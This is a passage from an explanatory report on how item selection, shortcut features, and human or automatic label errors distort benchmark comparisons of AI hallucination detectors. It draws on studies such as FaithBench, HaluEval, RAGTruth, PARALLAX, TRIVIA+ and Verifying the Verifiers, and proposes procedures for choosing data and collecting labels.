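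Test data can also favour a new detector when items are selected by how existing detectors behaved on them. Suppose detectors A, B and C are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A researcher runs A and B on 1,000 answers and keeps only the 180 or so on which they disagree. Exactly one of the two is right on each of these answers, so A and B both score about 50%. C played no part in the selection, so it is still right on about 162 of the 180, or 90%. C therefore appears to be 40 points better than A and B, although all three are equally good.

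Bao and colleagues selected the summaries for FaithBench in a similar way. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and kept groups of ten summaries in which the detectors disagreed on at least seven. They did this because experts' time is expensive and little can be learned from an obvious hallucination. On the resulting benchmark, the five detectors used for selection had an average macro F1 of 35.6%, while the seven others averaged 45.3%. The top three places went to versions of MiniCheck, none of which was used for selection.

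Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same answers, so the effect is smaller than in the invented example, and the five detectors may also simply be weaker. One of them was Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open, so the company's selection probably hurt its own results. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for difficult samples. A claimant who collected a leading judge's mistakes and then tested a new detector on them would benefit from the same effect.

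The remaining route is a shortcut, a feature of the text that goes with the label but has nothing to do with whether the content is true or supported. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains several. For its question-answering part, the researchers took questions and correct answers from an existing collection, then gave ChatGPT each correct answer and asked for a plausible wrong one. For example, the correct answer "U.S. Highway 60" was paired with "U.S. Highway 70". Because all the wrong answers come from ChatGPT and all the correct ones from elsewhere, a trained detector can learn to recognise ChatGPT's style. The instructions also let the wrong answer run about five words longer than the correct one, which may make length a clue.

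HalluMix contains a possible shortcut of a different kind. To imitate a search that returns useless results, Emery and colleagues added ten unrelated passages to the source documents, but only for faithful answers, so that no added passage could accidentally support a hallucinated one. For example, a statement about the video game *Final Fantasy* comes with passages about a shot pet pig and a heavy-metal album, and their presence is enough to identify the statement as faithful. Nothing suggests that any of the seven detectors used this clue, but a detector trained on similar data could learn it.

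Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody manipulated. RAGTruth contains real model answers for three tasks, and one of them, turning structured data into text, produces far more hallucinations than the other two. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tried a rule that flags every answer from this task and passes everything else. In their test set of answers by Llama 2 7B, the counts were:

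| Task | Hallucinated | Sound | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 123 | 27 | Flag all |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | Pass all |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | Pass all |
| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 sound ones (87.9%). For a detector that gives only a yes or a no, AUROC is the average of these two rates, here 0.712. ReDeEP, then one of the best detectors on RAGTruth, reached 0.73 to 0.75 by analysing the model's internal activity. The version of ReDeEP that scored 0.73 overall scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. Most of its apparent success came from giving higher scores to answers from the task with more hallucinations.

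A detector that relies on such a clue is using real information, since data-to-text answers are more likely to be faulty. But the clue doesn't help a buyer who checks only one type of answer. Dubanowska and colleagues do not blame RAGTruth, because it reported results separately for each task. The problem arose when later researchers pooled the tasks into a single score.

### PARALLAX and its case against popular benchmarks

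Hussain and Kantarcioglu argued in *PARALLAX* (May 2026) that shortcuts account for much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detection methods, most of which check a model's internal activity for signs of hallucination. They ran all 22 on six collections with one main model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of them on two of those collections with eleven other open models.

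Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that in HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal collection, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a method can succeed by comparing wording. In RAGTruth and HaluBench, by contrast, a model answered freely and someone labelled the answers afterwards. To measure the shortcut, they built a control that uses only the words of the answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal collection, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flag any method that scores within 0.05 of the control, because it may be relying only on the shortcut.

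Two of their own methods reached a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval, which by this reasoning means very little. Another, called DRIFT, scored 0.96 there but only 0.62 when they replaced HaluEval's answers with ones that the model had written freely. They report that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, no better than guessing. Elsewhere, only DRIFT and SAPLMA consistently did better than chance. SAPLMA is a 2023 detector that trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the end of an answer. On HaluBench, DRIFT reached 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged about 0.88 across the twelve models.

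One of the two methods that passed, DRIFT, is therefore Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own, but there is little sign that they favoured it. The other, SAPLMA, is someone else's work and did equally well. They also report that a version of DRIFT without its distinctive comparison between layers averaged slightly higher than the full method on both collections they tested with all twelve models.

Treating HaluBench as a clean collection is a bigger problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as freely generated answers labelled by an automatic judge. According to Ravi and colleagues, who built it, much of HaluBench consists of original answers and versions of them that GPT-4o deliberately altered, and about 10,000 of its 15,000 items come from HaluEval. So the main evidence that DRIFT and SAPLMA work comes largely from data that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reject elsewhere in their study.

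The control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results table, which confirms that the dataset is not clean, although a diagram in the same paper shows a score of about 0.50. DRIFT still beats 0.77 by a good margin, but its 0.729 on TruthfulQA is only 0.04 above the control, so the study should have flagged that result under its own rule.

The claim about RAGTruth does not match the results table either. The stated range is 0.43 to 0.57, but the table gives 0.39 for a method called PRISM and 0.78 for one of the study's own methods, which measures how much the model's internal activity varies across repeated answers. If 0.78 is correct, at least one method can detect hallucinations on RAGTruth, and the study's most striking conclusion fails. Other figures also conflict, such as DRIFT's score on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in the table that is supposed to verify it.

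The control itself has a flaw that anyone can check by hand. Hussain and Kantarcioglu define its score for an answer *r* as:

score(*r*) = similarity(hallucinated answer, reference answer)

Similarity here is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the words of two texts and gives rare words more weight. The right-hand side does not contain *r*, so the score does not depend on which answer is under test. For the highway question, the formula compares "U.S. Highway 70" with "U.S. Highway 60" and gives the same number, say 0.7, for both answers. Suppose a second question gives 0.2 for both. The hallucinated answers then score 0.7 and 0.2, and so do the correct ones. Of the four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, the hallucinated answer scores higher in one, lower in one, and ties in two. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5.

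The result is the same for any number of questions, because the two lists of scores are always identical. If the test uses only one randomly chosen answer per question, AUROC is still 0.5 on average. The printed formula therefore cannot explain a score of 0.98.

Comparing the answer under test with the reference answer instead would make the control fail in the opposite way. Every correct answer would match the reference exactly, so the control would score close to 1 on almost any benchmark because it was given the correct answers. A fair control can use only what the detectors are given. The calculation actually run may have been more sensible than the printed one, and the code would show what it was.

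PARALLAX also describes HaluEval's standard test inaccurately. In that test, Li, Cheng and colleagues show the model one answer, chosen at random from the correct and the hallucinated one, and ask whether it contains a hallucination. They showed ChatGPT a correct example alongside the answer only in a side experiment, and ChatGPT's accuracy on questions fell from 62.6% to 49.2%. If the prompt in PARALLAX contained both answers, that was part of PARALLAX's own setup.

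HaluEval is still suspect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues recorded a near-perfect score on it, far above any on natural hallucinations, as one would expect if its artificial errors carry clues that real errors lack. Testing a benchmark with a simple control is also a good idea. But a claimant who wants to cite the 0.98 figure, or the finding that nothing works on RAGTruth, should recalculate it first.

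### Detectors that fail on new data

A more direct way to find out whether a detector has learned something general is to train it on one collection and test it on another. Dubanowska and colleagues did this with RAGTruth and SQuAD, a question-answering collection, using methods that read the internal activity of Llama 2 7B:

| Method | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD after training or tuning on RAGTruth |
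|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple classifier) | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) | 0.699 | 0.503 |

The methods differ by up to 10 points on RAGTruth but only up to 5 on SQuAD, where all of them are close to guessing. Their order also changes, with logistic regression falling from first to third. A buyer whose data is unlike RAGTruth would have learned almost nothing from the RAGTruth scores. Even a method that needs no training can depend on the data used to choose its settings. On Dolly, another collection, ReDeEP with Llama 3 8B scored 0.622 when its settings were chosen for Dolly and 0.501 when they were chosen for RAGTruth.

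Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a similar pattern for DRIFT. Trained on HaluEval, it scored 0.507 on RAGTruth but 0.725 on HaluBench. Most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so DRIFT was tested largely on the kind of data it had trained on. This is a simpler explanation of the higher score than theirs, which is that the method transfers between collections of the same type. They had also put HaluEval and HaluBench in different groups.

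Yeats and colleagues show one reason transfer fails. They generated questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list, then gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect answers to read. One detector, which measures how spread out the model's internal activity is, had an AUROC of 0.92 for large errors in multiplication, 0.69 for dates and 0.53 for counting. When they pooled the three, its AUROC was 0.57.

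Pooling subjects can lower a detector's AUROC when the typical score differs between them. Suppose a detector gives a correct arithmetic answer a score of 2 and an incorrect one 3, and gives a correct history answer 6 and an incorrect one 7. It separates the answers perfectly within each subject. But the incorrect arithmetic answer scores lower than the correct history answer, so one of the four pairs of an incorrect and a correct answer is in the wrong order, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. No single threshold works for both subjects. On RAGTruth, pooling instead made ReDeEP look better than it was on any single task. A claimant should therefore report each task separately.

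Yeats and colleagues propose a correction that compares each answer's score with the scores of altered copies, in which the number is 1, 2 or 5 higher or lower. It raised the pooled AUROC for small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. But they had also created the incorrect answers by adding a whole number to the correct one, so the method and the test rely on the same kind of change. It is still unknown whether the correction helps with errors such as a misquoted contract or an invented side effect.

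Kulkarni and colleagues tested detectors that read only the text, including Critic, a classifier trained on conversations. Critic scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of conversations from the Begin benchmark. On HaluEval it scored 0.53 for questions and 0.49 for conversations, which is below the random baseline. Since it failed on HaluEval's conversations too, it had evidently not learned to check conversations in general.

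The "mirage" in the study's subtitle refers to a different failure. Most answers in two of the Begin sets were hallucinated, and two of the metrics labelled every answer a hallucination. Their correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of GPT-4 and Critic, so they seemed to agree with much better evaluators. Someone who tested only on those two sets might have mistaken the two metrics for working detectors.

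GPT-4, used as a judge with no special training, had steadier scores, ranging from 0.66 to 0.84 across the five sets, and the highest average. Emery and colleagues also found that detectors trained for the task did not generally beat general-purpose models with suitable prompts. This is some evidence that prompted judges work better on new data than small trained detectors do, though the ranking of judges can still change between datasets.

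### A procedure for choosing the data

A claimant can guard against most of these problems with five steps, and a reader can use the same steps to check a published claim.

1. **Sample the intended use.** Take a random sample of outputs from the system that the evaluator will check, and have people label them. If the claim is about a general product with many kinds of customer, take samples from several. Do not keep only the difficult or interesting cases. If labelling is too expensive without some selection, choose the cases by a rule that does not depend on any evaluator in the comparison.

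2. **Add public collections that are really independent.** Different names are not enough. HaluBench contains items from both HaluEval and RAGTruth, so good results on all three partly count the same evidence twice. HalluMix and HaluBench both draw on PubMedQA and DROP. For each collection, list the original sources, who or what produced the errors, and any overlap with the evaluators' training data. At least one collection should be unlike anything the claimant used for training or for choosing settings, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend.

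3. **Let someone else choose at least one dataset.** This person should have no stake in the result and should choose after the claimant has finished developing the evaluator. A customer or a university group could do it, and so could a competitor. If two rival companies each choose a dataset and the same evaluator wins on both, the claim is much stronger than either dataset alone could make it.

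4. **Try to succeed without doing the task.** Score every dataset with a few crude rules, such as flagging the longest answers or flagging everything from the task with the most faults. For faithfulness, also train a simple classifier that sees the answers but not the sources. Nobody can tell whether a source supports a statement without reading the source, so if this classifier does well, the answers are giving away their labels. An evaluator that scores 0.75 where a crude rule scores 0.71 has shown very little, and a lead over a rival on that dataset may only mean that it exploits the clue better.

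5. **Report every dataset separately, including the losses.** An average hides reversals like the one on HalluMix, where the overall winner came sixth on summaries. If the evaluator wins on short answers and loses on long ones, the claimant should claim only the short answers. If it wins on public collections but loses on the sample from a buyer's own system, that buyer should go by the sample, provided it is large enough to tell the two evaluators apart.

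## Human labels that are wrong or disputed

People who label test data get many of the labels wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured this while building TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 answers drawn from documents, some very long. They trained 18 annotators in two rounds and checked their work. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

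Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore collected several labels for each answer. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence of an answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. For the rest, the team dropped the weakest annotators and had three people label each answer. An answer counts as hallucinated if the majority finds at least one sentence in it that the source contradicts or does not mention. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.46) on items with three independent votes.

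Taking the majority label removes many errors but not all. If two people were each right 77% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would be right in about 92% of the yes-or-no cases where they agreed. The measured figure is 89%, which suggests that annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences. Even in a carefully labelled collection, perhaps one label in ten is wrong.

### Errors unrelated to the evaluators

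Suppose an evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right on a share *a* of the items, while a share *e* of the labels is wrong. Suppose also that wrong labels are equally common among the items the evaluator gets right and those it gets wrong. The evaluator then matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the items, or both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e. Adding these gives:

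observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

When two evaluators face the same labels, the first term cancels out of the difference between them:

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If 10% of the labels are wrong, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with 85% scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and even a perfect evaluator would score only 90%. The smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, so the test needs about 1 / 0.8², or 1.56, times as many items. Random label errors can hide a real difference, but on average they can't create or reverse one unless more than half the labels are wrong.

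Anyone who knows the label error rate *e* can recover the true accuracy by calculating (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). When *e* is 10%, an observed accuracy of 82% becomes 90%. Medical researchers use similar corrections, with separate error rates for sick and healthy patients. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two of these corrections. In one clinical dataset, where biopsies served as the labels, the better method raised a cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. But in simulations, both methods failed when the test and the labels tended to be wrong about the same patients. This problem is most serious when another automatic system supplies the labels.

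Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues made it possible to check the formula. They changed 15% of the TRIVIA+ test labels in several ways and scored the same detectors again. One way was to flip labels at random. Another imitated poorly trained staff by picking annotators and using their labels wherever these differed from the final ones. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Evaluator | Final labels | Formula for 15% errors | Random flips | Dissenting annotators |
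|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 71.0% |
| Judge, plain prompt | 74.9% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Judge, prompt with examples | 73.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 71.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 72.7% | 65.9% | 60.5% | 71.6% |
| Judge, optimised prompt | 71.8% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 69.9% |

For the three judges, the formula is right to within about a point. SelfCheckGPT and the trained Mistral model fell much further, and SelfCheckGPT dropped from first place to last. This is probably because these two produce scores, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the score thresholds to maximise F1 on the test set. Retuning on noisy labels favours a threshold that flags more answers, which lowers accuracy.

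Using the dissenting annotators' labels lowered accuracy much less. The plain judge lost 2.5 points, where the formula gives 7.5. Changing a label makes the judge's verdict wrong if it had matched the old label and right if it hadn't, so a loss of 2.5 points from changing 15% of the labels means that the judge had been right on only about 58% of those items, compared with 74.9% of the whole set. People and judges have trouble with the same items, so real label errors don't shrink every gap by a fixed factor. When the team replaced final labels with scattered dissenting ones instead of whole annotators' work, the plain judge's lead over the optimised prompt grew from 3.1 points to 3.7.

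### A relabelling that changed the ranking

To find out how much bad labels affect a ranking, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 public benchmarks. In each item, the evaluator has to decide whether a document supports a statement. They ran four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) on every item and selected the items where at least one model contradicted the label, about 40% of the set. Three automatic judges then assessed each model's explanation, and only items whose explanation satisfied all three were kept, which left 344 for people to inspect.

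Five of the researchers reviewed the items, with two assigned to each. They read the model's explanation and judged whether its reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. They counted the original label as wrong in the 117 cases where both reviewers found the reasoning correct and not debatable. They decided that the model was wrong in 68 cases and classed the other 159 as ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, whether the article supports the statement depends on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are both names for Manchester United. The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round, so the line between "wrong" and "ambiguous" is uncertain.

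Seo and colleagues then corrected the 117 labels, removed the 159 ambiguous items and ranked nine evaluators again, all without worked examples in the prompt, which would have helped most of them. The top five afterwards were:

| Evaluator | Macro F1 before (rank) | Macro F1 after (rank) | Macro F1 on the ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
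| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |

MiniCheck, a small detector trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. It looked slightly better than o1 in the original results but clearly worse in the new ones.

### Why it is not enough to recheck disagreements

People re-examined a label only when a language model had contradicted it. In medicine this is called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts usually advise against it because it produces biased estimates.

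Rechecking only the labels that one evaluator contradicts can give it an unfair advantage over another. Suppose evaluators A and B are each right on 90% of 1,000 items with two possible labels, 10% of the human labels are wrong, and all the errors are unrelated. Both evaluators score 82% against those labels. Experts then recheck the 180 items on which A contradicts the label and correct 90 wrong labels, all in A's favour. They don't recheck the 10 items on which A and the label are both wrong, because the two match. A's score rises to 91.0% and B's to 89.2%, although the experts made no mistakes and the evaluators are equally good.

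The bias grows if A's explanations influence the experts. If the experts wrongly side with A in a fifth of the 90 cases where A is wrong and the label is right, A scores 92.8% and B 87.8%, a 5-point gap even though the two are equally accurate.

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, tells manufacturers not to use results altered in this way. It says no valid method exists for estimating sensitivity and specificity from rechecked disagreements alone. Estimating them also requires rechecking at least a sample of the agreements against a reliable reference.

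The results of *Verifying the Verifiers* show signs of this bias. On the ambiguous items, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, while random guessing would give roughly 40 to 50. To score that far below chance, an evaluator must contradict the recorded label almost every time. The selection of items explains this more simply than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. An item could get onto the list only if one language model had contradicted its label, and other language models tend to give the same verdict. Removing such items helps every evaluator that resembles the four screening models. Of the nine evaluators, o1 gained the most from the cleaning (12.7 points) and MiniCheck the least (7.8).

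The cleaning also made the standard more lenient. The cleaned set has 25 more supported statements than the original and 176 fewer unsupported ones. o1 classified about 85% of the ambiguous statements as supported, and MiniCheck 56%. A buyer who wants a warning whenever support is debatable might therefore prefer MiniCheck's behaviour, which improves its score under the original labels but doesn't affect it under the cleaned ones.

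Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking. This removes the most direct advantage, but not the advantage for models similar to them. OpenAI, for example, made o1 and two of the screening models. The study also introduces its own detector, ClearCheck, which the team trained on verdicts and reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B, another of the screening models. ClearCheck and MiniCheck scored almost the same on the original labels (73.6 and 73.4), but ClearCheck led by 83.8 to 81.2 on the labels the team had cleaned. However, part of MiniCheck's training data also came from the same Llama model.

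A small number of remaining label errors could reverse the new ranking. If macro F1 is treated as accuracy, which is close enough on a nearly balanced set, o1 leads MiniCheck after cleaning by about 67 of 1,590 items. Where the two evaluators differ, correcting a label in MiniCheck's favour narrows the gap by two items, so roughly 34 such corrections would erase the lead. That is 2.4% of the 1,405 items that nobody inspected. The screening would tend to miss these errors, because o1 agrees with the wrong label and similar models probably do too. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that uninspected items may contain errors, but expect few. The 117 corrections are probably mostly improvements, since two people accepted each one, but they don't establish that o1 is the better evaluator.

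### Hallucinations that annotators overlook

Two people labelled each answer in RAGTruth, and they agreed on 91.8% of answers, according to a summary by Greyling. But later annotators found many hallucinations that the original ones had left unmarked.

Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus* (RAGTruth++) is a relabelled set of 408 RAGTruth answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that relabelling raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865, so the original labels had missed 90% of them. They then relabelled the whole test set of 2,675 answers to make RAGTruth-Enhance, which has 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers and 3.1 times as many marked passages as the original. By that count, the original annotators missed about 40% of the hallucinated answers and 68% of the passages. Their high agreement did not rule this out, because annotators who overlook the same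 error still agree.

Some of the new marks correct plain oversights. In one source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model's answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Others reflect a stricter standard. The largest group, 39% of the added passages, is generalisations that go beyond the source, such as calling a country a "common route" when the source describes it only as the easiest way in. Yu and colleagues therefore made their labels stricter, whereas Seo and colleagues made theirs more lenient. Both describe the result as an improvement, and both can be right because they relabelled different material. However, a detector tuned to one standard may do badly on the other.

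Missed hallucinations do more harm than random errors because they all go in one direction. A detector that finds a hallucination the annotators overlooked gets a false alarm on its record. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the annotators miss 240 of them, the same 40% as in RAGTruth. Detector A is thorough and Detector B is cautious, and neither is more likely to miss the hallucinations that the annotators missed:

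| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% |
| True accuracy | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy on the incomplete labels | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| True balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Balanced accuracy on the incomplete labels | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The worse detector has the higher accuracy. The 1 − 2e formula does not apply, because it assumes that wrong labels are equally common among sound and faulty answers. Balanced accuracy still ranks the detectors correctly, since the missing labels shrink every detector's distance from 50% by the same factor (here 0.625). That is a good reason to report it whenever annotators may have overlooked faults.

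Something similar may have happened in real comparisons. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a plain judge on the question-answering part of the original RAGTruth. Its precision was only 48%, against 64% for a model trained on RAGTruth's own labels, and the trained model also had a higher F1. Some of the judge's apparent false alarms were probably hallucinations the annotators had missed, while the trained model had learned from examples in which such passages counted as free of hallucinations.

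Yu and colleagues do not give detector scores on the original labels, so their results can't show directly how relabelling changes a ranking. They do give F1 scores on both relabelled sets:

| Detector | RAGTruth++ | RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART (their own) | 0.776 | 0.845 |
| Vectara's detector | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.371 | 0.681 |
| MetaQA | 0.352 | 0.182 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.244 | 0.286 |

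MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT rank in the opposite order on RAGTruth-Enhance and RAGTruth++, but the labels may not be the cause, because RAGTruth-Enhance also includes a task that RAGTruth++ lacks. Vectara's detector raised no false alarms on RAGTruth++ but found only 27% of the hallucinated answers.

RT4CHART's makers produced the labels of RAGTruth-Enhance, and they too rechecked disagreements. A language model flagged 1,546 answers where its verdict differed from the original label, and two of the researchers reviewed them. Unlike Seo and colleagues, they also checked a random sample of 70 from the 1,129 answers where the model agreed with the label. They found more than 98% of those labels correct, which means at most one error. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%, or almost 90 of the 1,129 answers. RT4CHART's lead on RAGTruth++ is better evidence,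 because its makers did not write that dataset's labels.

### A procedure for labelling

1. Write down how to treat borderline cases before anyone labels the test items. The TRIVIA+ guidelines let annotators look up general terms but not facts about particular people, events or dates. If an article mentions only "Docter" and the answer calls him Pixar's Chief Creative Officer, the annotator marks the title as not mentioned, even though it is true. Another team could reasonably choose the opposite rule. What matters is that the rule matches what the buyer wants to catch and that the evaluators' prompts describe the same standard.

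2. Have at least three people label each item independently. They should have no stake in the result, and they should see the source and the output but none of the evaluators' verdicts or explanations. For long answers, ask for a label on every sentence, as in TRIVIA+, because a person who gives one verdict on the whole text can easily skip an error in the middle.

3. Report how often the annotators agreed before they discussed anything, using kappa as well as a percentage. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends the same for medical studies that depend on experts' interpretations, because unreliable interpretation makes a test look worse than it is. Then have an expert search a random sample of answers for faults that everyone missed, since agreement cannot reveal those.

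4. If some labels need a second look, choose them by a rule that treats the evaluators alike. An item on which both give the same verdict adds the same amount to both accuracies, whatever its label. To measure the accuracy gap, it is therefore enough to recheck every item on which the two evaluators differ, including those where the label favours the claimant. Each evaluator's own accuracy, and gaps in balanced accuracy or F1, also depend on the remaining items, so recheck a random sample of them and scale up the result. If 200 of 820 such items contain 2 wrong labels, the full 820 probably contain about 8.

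5. Publish the comparison with the disputed items and without them. Also score it once with every disputed item counted as faulty and once with every one counted as sound, which adapts the FDA's suggestion for medical tests that return unclear results. If the same evaluator wins all four times, the disputes don't matter. If the winner changes, the claimant can still say which evaluator is better on the clear cases, and should add how many items that leaves out.

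## Labels produced by another automatic method

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have a program label the test answers instead. For *JudgeLM* (2023), researchers trained small judges on 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts, which cost about $4,000. Automatic labels are especially common in tests of detectors that estimate how unsure a model was of its own answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels used in 14 studies of such methods. Two studies used human labels, five used a word-matching score called ROUGE, two used similar scores, and five used a language-model judge.

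These tests usually start from questions with short reference answers. A model answers each question, and the labelling method, or labeller, compares the answer with the reference. The usual choice, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-L combines the two into an F1 score. If the score is below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, the labeller marks the answer as a hallucination.

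*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers that "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference is just "1813". The answer is right, but only one of its 12 words matches the reference. Precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, so the answer counts as a hallucination. In another example, a model says a television season has "23 episodes", and the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes at a threshold of 0.3.

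If the reference answer is one word, a correct n-word answer containing that word scores 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, every such answer of six or more words is labeled a hallucination. Most references in the question sets that Ielanskyi and colleagues examined are one or two words long, so labels of this kind depend heavily on answer length.

A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase and ignore extra words. The test of *CHORD* (2026), a detector, uses GPT-4o labels for this reason. Judges generally make fewer mistakes than ROUGE, but they can still make the same mistakes as the evaluator being tested.

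### Errors that one contestant shares

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have the wrong label. Evaluator A is right on 90% of all items, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the labels. Evaluator B is right on 90% of the well-labelled items, but on 80 of the other 100 it makes the same mistake as the label:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 well-labelled items | 810 | 810 |
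| Right on the 100 mislabelled items | 90 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 83% |
| Matches the label on the 900 well-labelled items | 810 | 810 |
| Matches the label on the 100 mislabelled items | 10 | 80 |
| Observed accuracy | 82% | 89% |

B is 7 points worse but looks 7 points better. In general, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong and an evaluator repeats a share *c* of those wrong labels:

observed accuracy = true accuracy + e(2c − 1)

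Here *e* is 10%. A repeats 10% of the wrong labels and loses 8 points, while B repeats 80% and gains 6. The gap between them shifts by 2*e* times the difference in *c*, which is 14 points. Testing more items doesn't reduce this shift, because it isn't due to chance. Knowing that the labels are 90% accurate doesn't help either, because the gap would be correct with the same number of label errors if A and B repeated the wrong labels equally often.

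Research on medical tests offers similar evidence. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. The differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Odds ratios, another way to express such comparisons, were biased even when the errors were unrelated, which is a reason to report plain differences.

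### Length as a shared source of error

A detector and a labeller can share errors even if neither was built from the other, because both may respond to the same feature of an answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that a bias present in both shifts AUROC systematically, and measured this for answer length. One common detection method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to have lower products. ROUGE also tends to mark long answers wrong, so the method gets credit for flagging them even when they are correct.

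AUROC compares a detector's scores for answers labelled faulty with its scores for answers labelled sound, and the proof allows for wrong labels in both groups. Label errors unrelated to the scores shrink the gaps between detectors but don't change their ranking, as with accuracy. But if a detector gives unusually high scores to the sound answers that the labeller wrongly marks as faulty, those errors raise its AUROC, while unusually low scores for those answers reduce it. This effect differs between detectors, so it can change their ranking.

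Four answers are enough to show this, with ROUGE-L and a threshold of 0.3:

| Answer | Words | Truth | F1 | ROUGE label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Published in 1813" (reference: "1813") | 3 | Sound | 0.50 | Sound |
| The sentence about Jane Austen (reference: "1813") | 12 | Sound | 0.15 | Hallucinated |
| "23 episodes" (reference: "24 episodes") | 2 | Hallucinated | 0.50 | Sound |
| A wrong answer that shares no words with its reference | 14 | Hallucinated | 0 | Hallucinated |

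A detector that only counts words has a true AUROC of 0.5 here, no better than guessing, because the hallucinated answer is longer in two of the four pairs. Against the ROUGE labels its AUROC is 1, because both answers labelled hallucinated are longer than both labelled sound. A perfect detector, which gives the two wrong answers a score of 1 and the two right ones 0, has a true AUROC of 1 but an AUROC of 0.5 against the ROUGE labels.

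Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven labellers, on answers by four models to four sets of questions. Measuring an answer's length did about as well as real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap with a reference answer, but ranked last when language models produced the labels. The researchers also had four people label each of 450 randomly chosen answers, and the language-model labellers agreed with people best. Length is probably not the only factor that affects both detectors and labels. An unusual word, for example, might make a model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

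### How detectors fared when the labels changed

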